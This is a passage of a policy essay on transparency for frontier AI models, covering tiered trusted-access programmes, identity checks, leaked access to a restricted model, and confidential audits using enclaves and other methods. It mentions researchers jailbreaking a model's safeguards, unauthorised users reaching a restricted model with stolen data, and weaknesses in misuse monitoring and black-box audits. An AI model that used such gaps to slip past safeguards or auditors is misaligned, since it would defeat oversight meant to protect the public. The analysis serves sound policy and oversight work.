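The proposal built partly on a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress has not created the coordinator. California's quarterly summaries cover the risks of internal use and might reveal a new capability, but a company does not have to report finding one in a test as an incident. The EU's model reports include an outline of how the company expects its next models to differ. Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse, collects reports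 of software flaws, not of what models can do.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was closer to the cyber example, but the company itself chose which defenders got early access to its model. A government coordinator could include organisations that a company has no commercial reason to help, such as small utilities.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed another reason to have a coordinator. One with technical staff could have tested Amazon's findings on other models before the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access, though it would have had to work quickly.

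A coordinator's files would attract thieves too, though a report that a model is good at something is usually less useful to them than a list of unpatched flaws. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the thief still has to gain access to it and get past its safeguards. A report about an open-weight model would be more dangerous, because anyone who read it could download the model and try to use that ability.

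## Tiered access for vetted users and researchers

People can still use a model's dangerous ability when the report about it is confidential. A developer can also control who uses the model and what it will do for them. Tiered access, which gives vetted users looser safeguards, could help defenders without helping attackers. It improves transparency only if some of those users can also test the developer's claims about the model.

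### From structured access to trusted access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane argued that researchers focused too much on which information about an AI system to publish. A model is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it without giving them the files needed to copy it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

Publishing selected information works well for facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but badly for know-how, because someone who knows enough to do the useful things usually knows enough to do the harmful ones too. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about its offensive answers and published the model without the code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

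Structured access relies on "use controls", which limit who may use a system and for what purpose, and on controls that stop people from altering or copying the system to escape those limits. Both work best when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use, change the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI ran its GPT-3 models this way. It treated some uses as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

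*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman saw a tension across these levels between concentrating power and reducing risk. The programmes running in 2026 subdivide the hosted levels, so two customers can send a company the same request and get different answers because of who they are.

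OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Anthropic went further in April by restricting access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received the model, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software did too. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations, all of which had to meet its security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened a programme with published criteria to a much wider group of security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier.

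### How an application works

Suppose a six-person firm tests hospitals' computer networks with the hospitals' permission, and Claude's safeguards keep blocking its work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains what the firm would have to do under the October rules.

The firm would first choose a tier. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems and the development of exploits, so the firm would need this tier. Specialized Access is for people who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic bans extortion, physical damage and several other activities in every tier.

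The firm would then prove its identity with its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying would show a physical photo ID and might have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company called Persona collects and holds the images.

Next, the firm would need evidence of its purpose. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year, and attest to security measures such as background checks and control over the devices its staff use. The attestation is the firm's own statement, so it is weaker evidence than a certificate that Anthropic can look up.

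Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed its reviews. After approval, the firm's administrator would turn on access for a separate workspace and add the testers named in the application. This tier allows up to 75 users. The firm couldn't yet use its access on the hospitals' networks, because the first approval covers only an organisation's own systems and client work needs a second approval. With that second approval, the hospitals could receive finished reports, but could not send prompts to the model or see its raw answers.

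By default, Anthropic retains the prompts and answers of everyone in the programme to look for misuse, and people may review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a policy violation. The retained prompts and answers may describe unrepaired flaws, so they would be valuable to an intruder. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control.

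### Programmes for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the company's access levels with a known flaw in widely used web software. Without trusted access, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working demonstration of the flaw. With trusted access, the same model writes one for a test environment but refuses to use it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available to a smaller group, will use it against a live system. OpenAI says it intended this version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 on security work, but not much more capable.

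Anthropic's access tiers also differ more in what users are allowed to do than in how capable the models are. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. On one cybersecurity test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Controlling access to Mythos alone would therefore achieve little, which may be why the October programme also covers Opus and Sonnet.

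In biology, both companies rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, whose research must fit their stated mission. OpenAI also leaves much of the monitoring to these organisations, asking them to name a person who oversees access and watches for insider threats, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life sciences model. Anthropic's Fable models block professional biology and drug development questions, so Anthropic worked with the US government on a separate programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos.

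| Programme | Who qualifies | What they get | Monitoring and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws | Launch announcement gives no monitoring terms |
| Anthropic's cyber programme, October 2026 | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Looser cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Anthropic keeps prompts and answers by default; people may review flagged use |
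| OpenAI's cyber programme, May 2026 | Verified individuals and organisations; a smaller group for GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewer refusals, or the most permissive model | Misuse monitoring; logins that resist phishing |
| OpenAI's biology programme | Organisations with a suitable research mission | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work | Customer oversees access and reports misuse within 24 hours |

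Specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules are harder to restrict. Anyone can already download many of them, including those that Microsoft's team used to redesign toxins, so the managed access that NTI has proposed would mostly affect future versions. General models are also becoming capable of this work. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, so a programme that controls access to a general model now also controls some access to biological design.

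### Whether outsiders can check a developer's claims

Shevlane did not intend structured access to make AI less transparent. Researchers could send a developer a tool for analysing its model, and the developer would run the tool and return the results. Or the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access if they promised not to reveal how to copy the model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) also recommended structured access so that academics could study companies' models. It called for standard rules and asked how to stop such programmes from reinforcing existing inequalities between institutions.

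The 2026 programmes are mainly for customers. They loosen safeguards, but their published terms don't offer a view of a model's internal workings. Anthropic's cyber programme covers work on an applicant's own systems and independent searches for software flaws, but its listed purposes don't include checking Anthropic's system cards. OpenAI's biology terms do include biosecurity research, so a group that studies AI risks might qualify, but only for activities OpenAI has approved.

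Vetted users have still confirmed some important claims. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published 45 days after the launch, says the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

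Outside checks also corrected the model's severity ratings. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as serious. Six independent security firms, with occasional help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. Anyone who relied on the model's ratings would have overestimated the number of serious flaws by about 60%.

This evidence shows that the model is useful, which is also what Anthropic wants customers to believe. Partners at first had less freedom to publish anything else. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that their original agreements with Anthropic included confidentiality terms, which the company relaxed the following month. Partners also have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a supplier, but Amazon, a launch partner, still took the Fable jailbreak to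 the government in June.

Tiered access is much less useful for checking claims about danger. Anthropic leaves its biology safeguards on in every tier of the cyber programme, so researchers can't use the programme to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher testing whether the company's monitoring catches misuse would have to attempt misuse, and could lose access for it. Developers arrange tests like these privately with evaluators they choose.

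Customers with access to both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 could check how much legitimate work the public safeguards block, which the public can't do. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, a very small difference. A university laboratory in the life sciences programme could run both models on its own work and see whether the difference is really that small.

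The companies also publish little about how their programmes perform. Anthropic gives its criteria, user limits and target waiting times, but its description of the cyber programme contains no figures for applications, refusals or withdrawn access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams without saying how many had applied or failed the vetting. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the checks work, as with IBBIS's restricted files.

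### What an identity check can't show

The US government's June 2026 order against foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to cut off every user, because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The company had been developing ID checks for some users since April, but they would not have solved the problem. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that in most states a driver's licence doesn't show citizenship, and that foreigners living in the United States on a visa can get one. A passport shows citizenship, but only for the person who presents it. As Greenberg Traurig notes, people also reach these models indirectly, through their employers' software and automated agents. One business account might pass on requests from staff and contractors in a dozen countries. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed its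 business customers to check the nationality of all those people that same evening.

The tiers are meant to separate people with good intentions from people with bad ones. A document can establish nationality but not intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a repair or an attack. Both companies therefore also ask about an applicant's work and monitor what the applicant does later. An ID check mainly makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after losing access.

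Identity verification also reduces applicants' privacy. Gizmodo reports that researchers found Persona comparing people's biometric data with government watchlists, and that the chat service Discord then dropped its plan to use the company. Anthropic says its contract limits Persona to verification and fraud prevention. Even so, a researcher who publishes under a pseudonym, or who fears their own government, may reasonably decide not to apply.

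### Who decides, and who is left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. They had good commercial reasons. Shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% after news of the model leaked in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were named as launch partners in April. The other five were not, although they could have been among the 40 or so additional organisations that Anthropic's announcement left unnamed. Anthropic may have chosen partners purely for the importance of their software, but its choices could still give some companies an advantage over their competitors.

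Competition between AI developers limits this power. SentinelOne, one of the five, appeared in OpenAI's announcement a month later as a user of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also says it doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants to replace case-by-case choices with objective criteria and automated checks. Clear criteria make favouritism easier to spot, but OpenAI's biology terms still let it suspend any customer at its sole discretion.

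Shevlane replies to this objection that a government or an independent body could set the rules. Open release lets everyone use a model but gives them no say over how other people use it. IBBIS already serves as the independent body for the restricted protein data from Microsoft's project, so the idea is practical on a small scale. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the right one to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but the company still runs its own access programme.

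So far the outside decision-maker has been the US government. When it began to ease the June order, it let only a small group of defenders use Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. American officials also help review each application for Anthropic's highest tier. Unlike a company, these officials answer to voters, but only American ones, and a foreign electricity company might not trust them to judge its application fairly.

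Small organisations and poorer countries have the most reason to complain about tiered access. The June expansion of Glasswing reached more than fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Most of the world was still left out. Anthropic now accepts individual applicants for Defense Access, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, but they need a paid plan. The higher tiers rely on professional certificates and accreditations, which are probably rarer and harder to afford in poorer countries.

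Prices have fallen. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after their credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes another way to address exclusion, through security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. A small hospital could use such a product to benefit from the model without employing anyone who could pass the checks. But a customer who sees only patches can't test the model, so this approach spreads the benefits more widely without adding any scrutiny.

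### Stolen and shared access

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, explains that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was located. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story came out.

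David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. His claim that China must already have the model is a guess, but arithmetic supports his general point. To use invented numbers, if each authorised user had a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing or sharing their access, an organisation with 25 users, the limit in Anthropic's highest tier, would have about a 2.5% chance of a leak that year. The chance would be about 71% across 50 such organisations and over 99% across 200.

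A developer that admits hundreds of organisations should therefore expect leaks and plan to catch them. From December 15, even Anthropic's Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow the long-lived keys that programs use to connect, which are easy to copy. OpenAI warns that it may limit access where it has less visibility, for example when a customer connects through another company's platform.

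A leaked login does less lasting damage than leaked weights because the developer can cancel it. But Anthropic could cancel the forum group's access only after noticing it, and the group apparently used the model for two weeks. Neither company says in its programme description how many shared or stolen accounts it has found.

### How long a restriction stays useful

When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it correctly predicted that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so for those abilities Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start of about five months.

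By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them (14%). More patches were on the way, and Anthropic thought its count had missed some. But several maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies repairing their own code with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Giving more people access to Mythos Preview would not have helped the overloaded maintainers much, but paying for more of their time might have.

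Developers can shift access restrictions to newer models as open-weight models catch up with older ones. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, released about two months earlier. As long as closed models stay ahead, restricting the newest one still keeps some capabilities from attackers. But once criminals can download an equally capable model without safeguards, strict checks on an older closed model mostly burden defenders, and the developer has good reason to relax them.

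## Audits that keep the sensitive material private

Even customers with trusted access to a model can't check its developer's most serious claims about danger. The developer can instead show confidential material to an auditor, who checks the claims and publishes only a conclusion. Investors similarly rely on an auditor's signed opinion about a company's accounts without reading its invoices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI companies, because many safety details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that test models, so they have a stake in the proposal.

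### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts, sometimes with the model's reasoning | How the product behaves | Any jailbreaks the auditor finds |
| Version without safeguards | Answers from a helpful-only model | What someone could do after getting past the safeguards | Dangerous answers, or the login itself |
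| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Finer measurements from fewer prompts | Clues to the model's size and design |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Hidden abilities and the causes of failures | The model, if the auditor can copy it |
| Internal documents and staff | Training methods, data, earlier test results, records of decisions | Shortcuts, omitted results and broken promises | Trade secrets and security weaknesses |

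*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts will miss too much. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can't rule out failures even after finding some. The auditor also tests the model and its filters together, and may not be able to tell which of them refused a request.

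Besides retraining the model, an auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push it towards a harmful answer, or look for evidence in its internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model slants its answers to suit a user's politics. Prompts alone only let an auditor collect examples, but white-box access lets them test whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. Finding no difference would be much stronger evidence than examples that the model isn't slanting its answers.

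*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit needs at least black-box access. Answers to prompts show how the system behaves, prompting works on any kind of model, and it carries less risk than deeper access. These are good reasons to start with prompts, and Casper and colleagues don't suggest abandoning prompting.

Later tests support much of their argument. A tester with only the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the DNA-screening weakness that SecureBio found with a helpful-only version. Amazon's researchers got past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. METR needed internal documents, not more prompts, to judge whether Anthropic's redactions were fair.

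The case for giving auditors a model's weights has been tested less on leading closed models, because outsiders rarely get those weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often still have only black-box access, little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

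### Terms in the EU, Illinois and AEF-1

"There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Brundage said of AI companies in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (January 2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice already included outside testing, and Illinois passed its audit requirement six months later.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to the companies' own testing. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. Evaluators must know the risk they are testing for, have security procedures, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The developer must give them suitable access, which may include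 the model's internal activity and a helpful-only version. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most tests, which is twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps keep private questions out of later training data.

The EU code lets a company skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as a possible source of extra uncertainty about the risk. If there are too few evaluators, many models could go without outside testing under the second exception.

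The code is also vague about what access is "appropriate", allowing best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. On that reading, a developer could sometimes comply by letting evaluators do little more than prompt the model.

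The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, and draft rules would make its access rights much clearer. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to Future of Life Institute (2026), the draft specifies that this access includes the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have.

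In Illinois, the annual auditor will examine the company rather than test each model. The audit requirement starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The signed act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes any material departures from the law, assesses the company's internal controls, lists the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and explains what information the auditors reviewed.

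A company with a weak safety framework could pass the audit, because the Illinois law lets companies set their own risk thresholds. But the audit also covers the law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor should check whether the company's published test results are true, not just whether it published them.

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event included speakers from METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND and SecureBio, has also released AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It is sensible for access to depend on what is being tested, since testing a chatbot for flattery may require only prompts, while testing it for a hidden backdoor may require access to its weights.

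SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it meets the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and tells readers which versions it received. If its access was too limited to assess something relevant, it says so in the public report. It discloses who paid, and never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers can read a report before publication and mark confidential business information, but they can't remove an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether this materially affects the conclusions.

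AEF-1 is voluntary and mainly governs what evaluators do. It can't force a developer to give evaluators access, but if enough respected evaluators refuse to work on worse terms, a developer that wants their endorsement will have to meet the standard.

### Testing on the developer's premises

Auditors and developers can protect their secrets from each other in several ways. Each method still requires someone to trust someone else.

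| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site testing | The auditor and their tests | A conclusion, after a check for secrets | The auditor to stay silent; the developer to show the real model |
| Protected hardware | Encrypted weights and test questions | Overall scores | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the software |
| Attested training | Training data and code | Weights with a signed record of how they were made | The same parties |
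| Zero-knowledge proof | Private weights or data | A proof that others can check | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

The simplest method is to bring the auditor to the model. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. An AI auditor would work in a secure room at the developer's offices with full access to the weights, and would leave without a copy. On-site testing works for a model of any size, because the weights never move. The main drawback is that it takes up people's time, including that of the developer's staff, who have to prepare the room, supervise visitors and answer questions.

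In remote testing of the kind Shevlane proposed, the developer runs the auditor's code on the real weights. This can offer much of the same access, and Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box" access. The developer can first provide a mock model to help the auditor write the code. The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. A small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but other internal measurements might let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

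Both arrangements protect the developer better than the auditor. If the tests run on the developer's computers, its staff may be able to see the questions. The auditor then has to rely on a promise that nobody will train a model on those questions.

### Running hidden tests on hidden weights

Protected hardware can keep each side's secrets from the other. A "secure enclave" is a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works as follows:

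1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts software that both can inspect.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of that software, using a secret built in at the factory. Each party compares it with the fingerprint of the published code.
3. The developer sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted questions and scoring code.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, once both parties have approved the code.
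5. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

Each side may also hide part of its own code from the other. Software then checks that the hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out.

In 2024, a small trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing much. The new pilot instead tested Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, using an NVIDIA H100 chip. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private prompts on harmful content. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%.

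The guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break it. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so an evaluator worried about Google would rely mostly on the chip makers and on software that OpenMined supplied. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that makers of this hardware have traded some resistance to physical attacks for speed, and a cloud provider houses the machines in its own buildings. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, so the next test would be more convincing on another company's cloud.

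Cost is no longer the main obstacle. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in an enclave without a graphics chip. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the audit measured a slightly worse model than the original.

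Newer graphics chips have a protected mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it slowed a model with 229 billion weights by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. Poor configuration could raise the slowdown to 30–40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. They measured speed but didn't test whether the protection could withstand an attack. The EU code already lists this kind of hardware among the ways to protect unreleased weights, so some developers may need it anyway.

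An enclave suits tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring. It is much less useful for finding something unexpected, because the evaluator sees only averages. If OpenAI's staff had seen only a score, they might never have noticed the flaw in their protein test.

The evaluator also needs to know that customers will get the model it tested, which on-site audits don't establish. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing a fingerprint of the tested weights in a public log. When someone later used the model, another enclave would confirm that its weights matched the fingerprint. This would work only if the developer also ran its live service on protected hardware.

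### Proofs about a model or its training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. A developer could prove that a particular model produced a given score, or that a published training process produced the model's weights. Nobody would have to trust a chip maker, as they would with an enclave. But these proofs need a lot of computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their own slow prototype, and Zingg and colleagues find that proofs of training need too much computing to be practical.

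Less computationally demanding ways to check training give weaker guarantees or don't yet work at the necessary scale. With "proof-of-learning", a developer keeps records from training so that someone else can repeat selected steps, but Zingg and colleagues conclude that this isn't robust enough. "Verifiable training" has worked for models with about 1 billion weights, but the auditor needs a lot of computing power, which would exclude most auditors of a leading model.

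In attested training, an enclave runs the important parts of the process and signs a record of them. Zingg and colleagues report that this has been shown only for small models and for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Asad and Grunseid's speed tests suggest that hardware is improving. Protected training of models with about 41–43 billion weights was only 10–13% slower than normal. But the tests used one machine with eight chips and did not measure traffic between machines. Developers train leading models on thousands of chips, so the tests don't show that attested training is ready for that scale.

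Even a perfect record would prove only that the developer followed the stated process. It couldn't show that the training data contained no backdoor or that the finished model was safe, so an auditor would still need to test the model.

### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, a developer may not tie an auditor's payment to the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

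Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to choose a lenient auditor. They also want an oversight body modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have more to fear than losing a client.

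Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on a single client or unpredictable donations. It suggests the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund with its members' money. That could raise money quickly, but the companies shouldn't also choose who receives it. Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate". An independent board would be better placed to decide when an assessment is needed.

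### Confidentiality and theft

Developers usually grant evaluators deep access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Such contracts can override even Transluce's disclosure policy. Evaluators could at least publish the terms that limit what they may report. Readers would then know whether an evaluator who didn't mention a subject had found nothing, hadn't looked or wasn't allowed to say.

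Mandatory audits may make companies more guarded. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could help regulators find a developer's failings and become evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to consider legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. A company could use privilege to get frank legal advice, but it might also try to hide embarrassing findings by routing them through its lawyers. Illinois reduces that risk by requiring the auditor's report to describe any material departures from the law.

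An auditor that works for several developers may hold details of weaknesses in all their models, which makes it an attractive target. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model or accidentally carry one company's methods to another. They recommend using accounts that expire automatically, giving each person access only to what they need, and dividing duties so that no one person sees everything. The Mythos Preview leak gives developers good reason to care about other organisations' security.

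Illinois lets developers bar auditors from copying or keeping material. This leaves less to steal, but an auditor whose conclusion is later challenged may no longer have the evidence for it. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards, but the law has no similar rule for the auditor's working papers.

### How much a conclusion tells the public

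The value of a pass depends on how likely the audit was to catch a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer in five has a serious hidden problem and that auditors never raise false alarms. If an audit with only black-box access catches 30% of these problems, a developer that passes still has about a 15% chance of having one. If a deeper audit catches 80%, the chance falls to about 5%. A reader who learns only that a developer passed can't tell which of these chances applies.

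Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their access and methods along with their findings. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* likewise recommends publishing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible. Most of this is safe to publish. An auditor can report that they had access to a helpful-only model for 20 days and read the company's incident records without revealing the model's outputs or the contents of the records.

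Brundage and colleagues describe the strength of an audit using four "AI Assurance Levels". The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more private information, relies less on the company's word and covers more of its operations. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so no audit can currently give the public that assurance.

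Audit findings also go out of date. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 about two months after releasing them, so a yearly audit in Illinois could cover several models that are no longer the company's latest. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A company's decision-making might need only periodic review, while a new model or a serious incident would trigger a new review.
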